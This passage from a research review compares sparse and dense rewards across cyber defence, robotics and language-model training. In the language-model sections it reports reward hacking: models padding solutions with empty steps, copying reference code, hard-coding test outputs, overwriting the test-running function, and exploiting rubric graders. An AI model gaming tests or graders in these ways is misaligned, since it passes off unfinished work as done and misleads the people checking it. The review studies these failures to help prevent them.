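Bates and colleagues say their finding holds only if the sparse reward is aligned with the goal and the agent encounters it often enough during training. They note that tasks in other fields may not begin at or near the goal, and they do not claim that sparse rewards are better everywhere.

The second condition is visible in their earlier work. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, compared the sparse positive and dense negative rewards in Yawning Titan with the defender moving first. Without decoys, the attacker then has the last word in each step, and the network is clean at the end only if the attacker happens to be idle, which has a probability of 10 percent. Decoys can prevent an attack in advance, so they make the reward available much more often. The table gives the average number of computers the attacker held:

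| Computers in the network | Sparse, no decoys | Dense, no decoys | Sparse, decoys | Dense, decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 | 0 | 3.30 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 | 1.36 | 8.42 |

The dense reward was better in networks of ten or more computers when there were no decoys, but the sparse reward was better at every size when there were. The reward functions were the same throughout, so which one is better depends on the network.

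The averages don't show that, in the 50-computer network without decoys, two of the 25 sparse-reward runs found the optimal policy, while none of the dense-reward runs did. The algorithm also affects how often sparse rewards succeed. With ten computers, only 10 of 25 sparse-reward runs were optimal under standard PPO, but all 25 were optimal with the modified version from the 2026 study. How often an agent must encounter a reward therefore depends on how efficiently it learns.

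### Minimum-time rewards on robots

Vasan and colleagues suggest a way to estimate in advance whether a sparse reward will work. They first trained a simulated arm with the guiding, contact and minimum-time rewards, with 30 runs for each. Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward, and more slowly and erratically with the minimum-time reward. But once fully trained, the minimum-time agents reached the target about three times as fast in the easy version of the task and twice as fast in the hard version, and they stayed on it longer. Even when scored by the guiding reward, they matched the agents trained on it in the easy version and surpassed them in the hard one.

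The other agents had trouble coming to rest at the target. Only the minimum-time task requires this, so the comparison on that task favours the agents trained for it. Their advantage under the guiding reward is more convincing.

In other simulations, the researchers found that success with the minimum-time reward depended on how often an untrained agent reached the goal. They set the threshold at ten times in 20,000 steps. The algorithm learns from random batches of 256 stored steps, so at this rate about one batch in eight contains a success (256 × 10/20,000 ≈ 0.13). By comparison, an agent pressing buttons at random has about a 1 percent chance of opening the 20-press lock in 20,000 presses.

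A designer can make successes more frequent without changing the goal by adjusting the time limit. For a Franka robot arm, limits of 3 and 6 seconds gave about 13 successes in 20,000 steps, while a limit of 30 seconds gave fewer than 8. A long limit gives the arm more time to find the target, but it can also leave the arm stuck somewhere useless for longer.

The researchers then trained four real robots to reach targets using camera images, with a reward of −1 per step. All four met the threshold and learned the task within 1.1 to 4.4 hours of robot experience. On the two robot arms, the researchers also compared this reward with a guiding reward based on how much of the target was in view and how well centred the target was. The agents trained with the constant penalty were marginally faster and stayed on target longer. This evidence is weaker than that from the simulations, but it shows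 that a constant penalty can at least match a guiding reward outside a simulator.

### Other results from robotics

In several recent experiments, dense rewards sped up learning but did not improve final performance. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learns to orient crystals in a scientific instrument. With a reward of −1 per step and +100 at the end, the agent learned more slowly than with a dense reward but eventually performed as well. *WoVR* (2026) compares two learned rewards for robot control, one that estimates progress and one that recognises only success. The progress reward gave faster gains at first, but both led to similar final performance. The progress reward also made collecting experience about three times slower because it requires a large vision-language model, so the researchers chose the sparse reward.

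In other experiments, dense rewards worked better than sparse ones. In *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025), two existing methods for training robot hands learned nothing useful from a sparse reward alone, but succeeded in 19 and 38 percent of attempts with a hand-designed dense reward. On two reaching tasks in *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025), a dense reward based on distance reduced an existing algorithm's shortfall by a factor of 3.6, even though the researchers measured performance on the original sparse-reward task.

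Dense rewards can also be hard to design for the tasks that need them. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) introduces a method guided by a formal description of the task. Standard algorithms performed comparably only on two tasks that mainly involve reaching a single goal in time, for which a dense reward is easy to write. On Unlock, a longer task, the new method succeeded in 88 percent of attempts, while the standard algorithms PPO and SAC never succeeded.

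Combining dense and sparse rewards can avoid some of these problems. In *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated arm to reach a block whose position it estimated from camera images, with an average error of about 1.4 cm. The arm learned quickly with a dense reward calculated from these estimates, but the errors limited the final result. The sparse reward was free of this noise, but the arm learned slowly with it. Starting with the dense reward and then switching to the sparse one gave a better result than either alone, though with only three runs for each. *DenseReward* (2026) instead keeps the sparse reward for success throughout training and adds a learned estimate of progress. This combination performed as well as the sparse reward alone or better.

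Work on walking robots deals more with how many terms a reward has than with how dense it is. Rewards for humanoid robots often have more than 20 terms, for things such as posture and foot placement. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used fewer than ten terms to train two models of humanoid robot in simulation to walk over rough ground while being pushed. Training took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. The reward is still dense, since it evaluates speed, posture and foot height at every time step.

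Some of the complexity in Seo and colleagues' method lies outside the reward. They increase the penalties gradually as the robot learns to stay up longer, and end an episode when anything but a foot touches the ground. They did not compare their reward with a longer one under the same algorithm, so their results show that a short reward can be sufficient, but not that it is better.

*OmniRetarget* (2025) gives one reason some rewards became so long. When humanoids learn by imitating recorded movements, designers add terms to compensate for errors in the recordings, such as unnatural foot contacts. With cleaner recordings, five terms were enough. It may therefore help to find out which defect a term was meant to correct before removing it.

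A short reward may also have to rely on what a robot can measure. A walking robot's speed is hard to measure without external cameras, so in *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) reward the robot for following a prescribed pattern of acceleration, which an onboard sensor can detect. Two simulated humanoids learned to walk from 14 minutes of experience, even though this reward replaces one measure with another, which was the riskier kind of change in Pan and colleagues' simulations.

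### How this fits with the factorial experiment

Shihab and colleagues found that dense rewards reduce hacking, most of all when the reward is aligned. Aligned sparse rewards succeeded in cyber defence and on robot arms, but these results may not contradict that finding, because the studies may use different definitions of density. For Bates and colleagues, a sparse reward can arrive at every step. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) even describes a continuous reward for forward speed as sparse, because it has no terms for intermediate behaviours. It's impossible to tell which definition applies to the factorial experiment without its reward functions.

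The studies also measure different things. An agent that learns poorly from a dense reward may get low proxy and true rewards. It hasn't hacked anything, so a reliable detector would not flag it. Dense rewards could therefore reduce hacking and still produce worse agents. A sparse reward can also produce a large gap between proxy and true performance, as when the sparse negative reward gave a perfect return to defenders who had lost nine computers. The two sets of results would be compatible if the sparse rewards in the factorial experiment were more like the sparse negative reward than the sparse positive one.

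The tasks also differed. Sparse rewards did best where an untrained agent already earned them regularly, because it either started at the goal or could reach it by chance. They did worst in long tasks where early success was rare. The advice to use dense feedback where possible is therefore too broad. A designer can first run an untrained agent and count how often it earns the sparse reward. If it does so regularly, extra terms may save some training time but can lead to a worse final policy. If it almost never does, the agent needs guidance, and potential-based shaping or a later switch to the sparse reward can reduce the risk that it learns to optimize the guidance instead of the task.

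## Experiments with language models

A sparse reward works if an untrained agent earns it often enough, and language models usually meet this condition more easily than robots. They learn from vast amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, so they can solve some problems from the start. Designers can therefore often use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The main choices are what grades the answers and whether to grade only the final result or also the work that led to it.

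### Where the reward comes from

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The reward usually arrives only at the end. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, distinguish three sources of reward:

- A *rule-based* or *verifiable* reward comes from a program. It may compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests.
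- A *learned reward model* is a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one.
- A *language model acting as judge* reads the answer and grades it, often using a written list of criteria called a *rubric*.

Many training systems then compare several answers to the same question. GRPO, an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, samples a group of answers and calculates the *advantage* of each:

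A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87. A rare success therefore has a large effect on the model, even if it is a hack.

In work on language models, a simple reward usually means one that a rule can check. Counting terms is not a useful measure of simplicity here, because a learned reward model also returns a single number.

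### DeepSeek's case for rules

By late 2024, DeepSeek was using rule-based rewards wherever it could, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called them "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". The following month, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described R1-Zero, a model trained only on rule-based rewards. It received two rewards with equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for putting its reasoning between designated markers. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model also increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although neither reward measured the quality of its reasoning.

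The researchers chose not to use neural networks to grade reasoning, either as whole answers or step by step. They had seen models exploit such graders in large-scale training, and retraining the graders would take more computing power and complicate the process. They also suspected that human ideas about how to reason would limit what the model could discover. Vasan and colleagues make a similar argument about robots.

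The DeepSeek researchers illustrate reward hacking with a training run in which the score from the learned model of helpfulness kept rising while performance in programming contests fell. This shows that the problem occurs, but not how often. The example is also limited because the grader scored helpfulness rather than the correctness of code.

R1-Zero's two rules left out some things users care about. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, R1, the researchers made the reward less simple but closer to the true objective by adding a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this slightly lowered performance on code, but they kept it because people prefer text they can read.

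For general requests, where no rule was available, R1's developers used learned models of helpfulness and safety. To limit reward hacking, they included preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. During that stage, R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The test was not independent of the reward, because the developers had used its prompt format to create the preference data. But human voters on the website Chatbot Arena also ranked R1 joint first, after adjustment for style, in January 2025.

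DeepSeek uses rule-based rewards for tasks where rules exist and briefly uses learned rewards for other tasks. Its researchers acknowledge that reliable rules are hard to write for tasks such as creative writing, and that scaling up reinforcement learning on these tasks remains an open problem.

### What a correct result can hide

A rule that checks only the result gives full reward to any correct answer, even one reached through two errors that cancel out. Yang and colleagues warn that models can learn to reach right answers for the wrong reasons, which makes them less safe and harder to explain.

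A solution with a correct answer can still be a harmful training example. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the answer checker began to accept long, highly repetitive solutions because their final answers were right. Training collapsed within five updates. Withholding reward from such solutions did little to help, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

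A model that writes code may pass the check without doing the task. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write fast programs for graphics processors, each meant to replace a slower reference version. In early experiments, a small model often copied the reference version or called it from inside its own code.

The researchers attribute this to how GRPO-style training calculates advantages. When a model cannot yet write a correct program, the copies are likely to be the only answers that earn a reward. If a single copy is the only rewarded answer among 16, its advantage is 3.87. If seven honest answers also succeeded, its advantage would be only 1. The researchers therefore switched to a stronger model, but it sometimes rewrote only the easy operations and left the important ones to an existing library. They then gave zero reward to any answer that used the library's functions.

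Attempts to hack a reward can also fail to earn it. *X-Coder* (2026) rewarded a model for the share of tests its programs passed. The researchers read 700 of the trained model's programs and found signs of hacking in 60, mostly sample inputs and outputs written directly into the code. Of these 60, 59 failed every hidden test. Only 134 of the 700 programs failed overall, so hacks made up 44 percent of the failures but less than 0.2 percent of the successes. Like the small model in *Kevin*, this one seems to have cheated mainly on problems it could not solve.

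A harder task doesn't always lead to more hacking, though. Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating carried over from their arithmetic task to programming benchmarks, but that every model cheated less on the harder benchmark. They suggest that cheating was also more difficult on that benchmark.

### Rewards for each step

Rewarding each step of a solution could address both slow learning and bad reasoning. The grader that scores the steps is usually a neural network called a *process reward model*. DeepSeek tried this approach and reported that it was hard to define a step, to determine whether a step is correct, and to prevent the model being trained from exploiting the grader. The researchers found such graders useful for choosing among finished answers but not worth the extra computation in training.

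*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how a reward model can be exploited. The researchers trained a process reward model on automatic labels. A language model wrote eight continuations from each partial solution, and the latest step was labelled correct if any of them reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing can easily pass this test, because it leaves the problem as solvable as before.

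The trained model learned to pad its solutions with such steps, some of them only a single word or an emoji. In the main experiments, a correct answer was worth 5 and each step up to 1, so six empty steps with a score of 0.9 were worth more than solving the problem. The table gives the accuracy of a small model on a set of competition mathematics problems:

| Training reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
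| None (before reinforcement learning) | 24.90 |
| Correct answer | 30.58 |
| Correct answer + learned score for the whole answer | 30.57 |
| Correct answer + raw step scores | 11.16 |
| Correct answer + clipped step scores | 30.30 |
| Correct answer + differences between step scores | 30.68 |
| Correct answer + clipped differences | 31.44 |

The figure for raw step scores is from the first of five passes through the data, because the model deteriorated further after that.

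*Clipping* subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so a step that scores below the threshold gets a negative reward and any other step gets zero. The *difference* method subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. The last step gets no step reward because the answer check covers it, and the second-to-last step keeps its full score. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their rewards are 0.1, −0.15 and 0.95, which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step.

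The intermediate scores cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so padding gains nothing. However, the score of the first step remains and the best policy could in principle change, unlike in potential-based shaping. Together, the two corrections turned a loss of 19 points into a gain of 0.9 points over the answer check alone, so they mainly prevented harm and improved only slightly on the simple reward.

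Another remedy is to reward progress. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) compares two rewards for each step of a solution, both based on the probability that a second model will finish the solution correctly. The first reward is this probability after the step, and the second is the change in probability from before the step to after it. Under the first reward, the model learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". If the probability of success is 60 percent both before and after this step, the first reward is 0.6 and the second is zero.

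Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards for each step, but Cheng and colleagues used the lowest step score instead, reasoning that a solution is only as good as its worst step. Suppose one solution has ten trivial steps that each score 0.9, and another has three useful steps that each score 0.95. The sums are 9 and 2.85, so adding favours the solution with trivial steps, while the minimums are 0.9 and 0.95, which puts the useful solution first.

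When the process rewards were summed, training collapsed at step 25 because the model learned to write introductory thoughts, which scored highly, without attempting the solution. Using the minimum reward instead kept training stable for more than 200 steps and matched the accuracy of training on checked answers in about 30 percent as many steps. This comparison doesn't count the human labelling that Cheng and colleagues needed to train their process reward model.

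Using the lowest step score as the reward favours short answers, because each additional step can lower that score but never raise it. At training step 270, the model began to reply with irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you" or with nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the grader reads from left to right and gives a harmless opening a high score even if nothing follows. They saw reward hacking in every run that relied only on step scores.

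Adding answer checks for 10 percent of the problems prevented this and gave the best average results on all three models tested. Nearly all of the largest improvement, from 49.3 to 53.3 percent, came from one of five benchmarks. On the other two models, the combination was between 2 and 3.8 points better than either reward alone. Two of the three models belong to the Qwen2.5-Math family, and the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) cites a finding that even random rewards can improve such models. An improvement over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence that a reward is good, and comparing rewards on the same model is more informative.

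Averaging step scores can also be exploited. In *ScalePRM* (2025), 40 percent of one reward depended on the average step score, and models learned to split simple operations into many small steps. If one step in four is wrong, 75 percent are correct. Splitting each of the three correct steps into ten raises this to 97 percent, although the error remains.

A model can also exploit the definition of a step. In *ExpRL* (2026), headings separated the steps in the model's answer. When the researchers combined step-level rewards with a length limit, the model almost stopped using headings, and many answers had one step or none. This didn't happen in a run without the length limit, but that run also used a different version of the model.

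Similar problems arise outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to criticise answers and rewarded for matching human criticisms. When the reward measured how many of the human criticisms the model covered, the model wrote far too many. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalised irrelevant criticisms, but after longer training the model kept repeating the same one. Its step-level reward rose while its reward for the final judgement fell.

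### Full credit or credit for each test

A process reward model gives feedback more often than an answer check, but it is also a neural network that can make mistakes, so its failures don't show that dense feedback itself is at fault. In *ScalePRM*, models obtained perfect scores from step-level graders within 50 to 100 training steps, while their accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell to almost zero. With a learned grader for whole answers, training went well until step 400 and then collapsed. This suggests that learned graders are vulnerable even when they give sparse feedback, but that step-level grading can make the problem appear sooner.

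Programming offers a cleaner comparison because the same tests can provide either a sparse or a dense reward. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared a sparse reward, which gave credit only for passing all tests, with a dense one, which gave partial credit for each test passed. The small language model they trained could cheat by overwriting the function that runs the tests.

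Hacking became widespread slightly later with per-test credit than with the sparse reward, but the difference was not statistically significant, and hacking ended up about equally common with both. The models discovered the hack no later with per-test credit, so any delay came after the first hack.

Wong and colleagues attribute this to the advantage of the first 50 hacks, which was smaller on average with per-test credit. Suppose a group contains one hack and 15 honest programs that each fail at least one test. With all-or-nothing credit, the hack earns 1 and the others 0, so its advantage is 3.87. Now suppose five of the honest programs pass no tests, five pass 40 percent and five pass 80 percent. With per-test credit, the group average is 0.44 and the standard deviation 0.35, so the hack's advantage is only 1.6.

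Wong and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage to the higher average reward. The advantage also depends on the spread of the rewards, because the algorithm divides by their standard deviation. If all 15 honest programs passed the same share of tests, the hack's advantage would still be 3.87.

A successful hack earns as much as a correct program under both rewards, so per-test credit does not make the reward better aligned where it matters most. It only strengthens the incentive for honest attempts early on. Shihab and colleagues' estimates imply that dense feedback should reduce hacking by 11 to 19 points even under a misaligned reward. The result for code doesn't support a reduction of that size, but it comes from one small model and one kind of loophole.

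Another argument for per-test credit is that tests can be wrong. X-Coder estimates an error rate of 5.27 percent per test. If errors are independent, a problem with 20 tests has about a 66 percent chance of including at least one faulty test. On such a problem, a correct program would earn nothing under all-or-nothing credit but most of the reward under per-test credit. X-Coder cautions that errors may be correlated or depend on the solution.

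Partial credit can also reward useless partial solutions. *ACE-SQL* (2026) describes a system that turns questions into database queries. One component selects the columns that the query needs, and another writes the query. A sparse reward for selecting exactly the right columns improved the first component by 2.7 points. A dense reward, based on how many of the right columns the component found and how many irrelevant ones it added, improved it by 0.8 points but left the whole system 1.5 points worse than before reinforcement learning.

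The researchers suggest that the dense reward favoured selections that looked reasonable but were incomplete. If a query needs three columns, finding two of them may earn most of the reward but still leave the query impossible to write. They also suspect that the dense reward dominated the joint training of the two components, so partial credit may not be the only cause.

### Rubrics

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single correct answer to check. A rubric divides a judgement about quality into criteria that a language model can grade one at a time. The usual reward is

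R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where s is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Some rubrics also subtract points for undesirable features. With its many weighted terms, a rubric is a complex reward.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that the weighted sum allows easy criteria to compensate for a critical one. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 4 points for warning of a dangerous drug interaction and 1 point for each of six features of style and coverage. An answer that omits the warning but has all six features scores 0.6, while one that gives the warning and has only one feature scores 0.5.

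One alternative is to group criteria and award a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the warning is grouped with three other features, an answer without it loses 7 of the 10 points. However, an answer that gives the warning but lacks one of those three features also loses 7 points. Grouping criteria thus goes partway back from per-test credit to all-or-nothing credit, and it likewise gives less feedback on incomplete answers.

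Even with suitable weights, a rubric can fail in two ways. The grader may accept an answer that doesn't meet a criterion, or the rubric may omit something important. A better grader helps only with the first problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model before and after training, using strong language models as judges. The judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they assessed overall quality without it.

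The researchers explain that the rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalised long-windedness, factual errors and irrelevant material. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that optimising an incomplete proxy eventually sacrifices whatever the proxy omits. The judges without a rubric were also language models, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about human judgement. Rewards learned from human approval also have problems, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made ChatGPT sycophantic.

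Adding criteria to a rubric can help or harm, depending on what they measure. A criterion for factual accuracy may close a gap in the rubric, while another point for coverage further rewards longer answers. Each criterion also adds a judgement that the grader can get wrong. The experiments suggest that designers should check what a rubric fails to penalise before they add more things to reward, though they do not establish an ideal number of criteria.

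*Rubric Dropout* (2026) addresses the grader's mistakes by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing as the model trains. To measure reward hacking, the researchers regularly grade the model's answers with both the training grader and a stronger model from a different family. A growing gap between the two scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training grader. But if both graders use the same rubric, both can give a high score to an answer with a flaw the rubric doesn't cover.

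*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training. The paper argues that existing countermeasures act during training and leave the rubric's defects in place. It considers the two approaches complementary because a repaired rubric still needs a grader that applies it correctly.

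## Experiments on how reward choices affect one another

A reward designer also chooses a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters, and the reward often has several terms. These choices can affect one another. In Bates and colleagues' experiments, adding a constant to a sparse reward disrupted PPO much more under some settings than under others. Other researchers have measured how strongly the best reward depends on the algorithm and how the terms of a reward interfere with each other.

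### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, used a version of the hungry-thirsty domain with episodes of 200 steps. The true objective is again the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Each reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers removed rewards that plainly favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with the Q-learning algorithm, using several discount rates and learning rates.

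They then ranked the rewards by how much true reward the agents collected and compared the rankings using *Kendall's τ*. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They also compared four algorithms on a smaller set of 107 rewards written by experts.

| Comparison | Rewards | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
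| Discount rate 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount rate 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.07 means that the two rankings agree on 53.5 percent of pairs, barely more than chance. Some individual differences were large. With one of the expert rewards, DDQN agents were fed on an average of 232,055 of a possible million steps, while A2C agents were fed on an average of 107.

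Not all of this is overfitting, because changing the discount rate can change which policy a reward favours. But the correlation between learning rates was only 0.11, even though changing the learning rate cannot change which policy a reward favours. Chance also lowers the correlations, because an average over ten runs is noisy. Even two batches of runs with identical settings would have a correlation below 1, so that correlation is the fair benchmark. But the largest differences persisted when the researchers repeated those cases 1,000 times with Q-learning and 30 times with the other algorithms.

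A reward that works with only one algorithm may be adequate for a designer who uses only that algorithm and checks the policy against the true objective. It becomes a problem when someone replaces the algorithm or uses the reward to compare two algorithms. The true objective was the best of the 107 rewards for PPO and A2C.

### Experts at work

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning to choose a reward, an algorithm and hyperparameters for the same task. Each had an hour, and the designers of the ten best agents each received a $10 bonus. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Almost all (97 percent) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the true objective.

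The researchers tested each participant's rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a final choice as overfit if another reward that the participant had tried did clearly better with at least one of these algorithms. By this measure, 15 of 22 participants (68 percent) overfit their rewards. One of them rejected a reward that kept DDQN agents fed for 138,092 steps and submitted one that kept them fed for 1,031.

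The 68 percent figure is weaker evidence than the computer experiments. "Clearly better" meant a difference of 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or only four steps per episode. Someone picking one of four rewards at random would also miss the best one for any given algorithm three times in four. The study shows that experts often settle on a reward that does worse with other algorithms, but it doesn't show that tuning caused this.

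Many of the submitted rewards also had a more basic error. When food and water were in opposite corners, the best policy under 53 percent of them did not achieve the true objective. Most participants (83 percent) had judged how good each state was in isolation, without considering how rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. This works if the food is close, but when it is in the opposite corner from the water, the agent gets more reward by staying at the water and collecting 0.5 per step.

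The distance matters because the agent has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. It becomes thirsty before reaching the food 27 percent of the time on a three-step walk and 61 percent of the time on a nine-step walk. The same reward can therefore be aligned in one layout and misaligned in another, even with the same algorithm.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn, which is similar to Knox's advice. They acknowledge that they studied only one domain.

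### Tuning rewards and hyperparameters together

If the best reward depends on the hyperparameters, tuning one and then the other may miss the best combination. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) mapped this dependence in LunarLander, a simulation in which a probe must land quickly. For each map, they varied one reward weight and one PPO hyperparameter together, testing every combination of 100 values of each with 10 random seeds, for a total of 100,000 training runs.

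The best weight for distance from the landing pad depended strongly on the hyperparameters, and the best weight for velocity less so. The best weight for tilting was nearly always close to zero. In some cases, a small change in a weight could make training fail.

The researchers then used an automatic search to tune the reward weights, the hyperparameters or both. They ran each search five times and trained ten new agents with the settings each run found. The table gives median performance on the true objective, which is landing time for LunarLander, distance walked for Ant and Humanoid, and dirt removed by a robot arm for Wipe. SAC is another widely used learning algorithm.

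| Task and algorithm | Better if | Reward tuned | Hyperparameters tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, PPO | Lower | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| LunarLander, SAC | Lower | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Ant, PPO | Higher | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Ant, SAC | Higher | 7,927 | 8,282 | 8,199 |
| Humanoid, PPO | Higher | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | Higher | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, SAC | Higher | 108 | 132 | 136 |

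Tuning the reward and the hyperparameters together helped most with Humanoid, the hardest walking task. With PPO, the default settings scored 4,196. Tuning the reward added 268 and tuning the hyperparameters added 630, but tuning both added 1,237, more than the sum of the separate gains. With SAC, the default settings scored 3,273. Tuning the reward added 2,011 and tuning the hyperparameters added 1,608, but tuning both added 2,760, less than the sum. The algorithm can thus affect whether the two kinds of tuning reinforce or partly replace each other.

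Joint tuning used no more compute than separate tuning. Every search had a budget equivalent to 133 full training runs for PPO or 80 for SAC, which took 4 to 120 hours depending on the task. In most SAC experiments, the joint search matched the better of the separate searches after about a third of its budget. It performed clearly worse only with PPO on Ant, and by a small margin.

But an automatic search can fit a reward too closely to the conditions of the search. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for rewards that help PPO solve small grid puzzles. The rewards track four "needs", which the agent satisfies by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping it or opening a door. The search and its checks took 1,560 training runs. When Metoyer retrained agents with fresh seeds, the scores of all three finalists from an adaptive search fell by 0.10 to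 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those of three finalists chosen from random candidates rose slightly. The adaptive search had probably favoured candidates that were lucky in their first six runs.

The reward that Metoyer selected from the adaptive search also helped on a puzzle the search had not used. But when Metoyer added an action that satisfied all four needs at once and trained new agents, the average success rate during training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. The search could not have penalised this exploit because the action did not exist when the search was run.

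### When the algorithm magnifies a small reward

Language models provide a clearer case of a reward that is harmless with one algorithm and disastrous with another. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained a model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. Some runs added a dense reward for predicting the next observation, equal to 0.1 times the change in accuracy since the last step. These changes cancel over an episode, much as in potential-based shaping, so they can add at most 0.1 to the total. (The theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't apply, because the score depends on the model's own predictions.)

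Wang combined this reward with standard GRPO and with a version that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. The table gives success rates at the end of training:

| | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward | 1.0% | 51.6% |

The prediction reward lowers success by 48.5 points with division but by only 1 point without it, an interaction effect of 47.5 points. Researchers would have attributed the drop to the reward alone if they had tested only the standard algorithm, or judged the reward harmless if they had tested only the version without division.

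The cause is easiest to see when every attempt in a group fails, because the attempts then differ mainly in the small extra reward. If four failed attempts earn 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Making the extra reward ten times smaller produces the same advantages. In Wang's experiments, training collapsed with a coefficient of 0.01 as well as 0.1. The model learned to stay in situations it could predict perfectly and stopped completing tasks.

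Many of Wang's comparisons use a single run per condition, but the collapse recurred in eleven runs with different model sizes, group sizes and coefficients. *RAGEN-2* (2026) supports the explanation by proving that the same division amplifies noise when rewards within a group vary little.

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that limits on the size of updates reinforce habits the Qwen model already has. Another is that its earlier training data included the benchmark. When given 60 percent of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with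 3.8 percent for a Llama model.

Some evidence points the other way. *TIER* (2026) describes a reward for software tool use that led to high scores with all three algorithms tested, which differed mainly in speed and stability. The researchers conclude that the reward matters more than the algorithm. However, they compared the algorithms by training reward, which shows that all three could learn from the reward but not that the resulting models were equally good.

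### Correlated components

The terms of one reward can also interact. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained the small language model GPT-2 to continue conversations. One term of the reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity as the true objective, in place of human ratings.

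When the researchers trained on either component alone, quality first rose and then fell. They call the component's value at the peak its *proxy point*. They then fitted a surface giving quality as a function of both components, and the best combination on it differed from the two proxy points found separately. A plausible reason is that training on one component also changes the other, so the useful amount of each depends on how much of the other the model already has.

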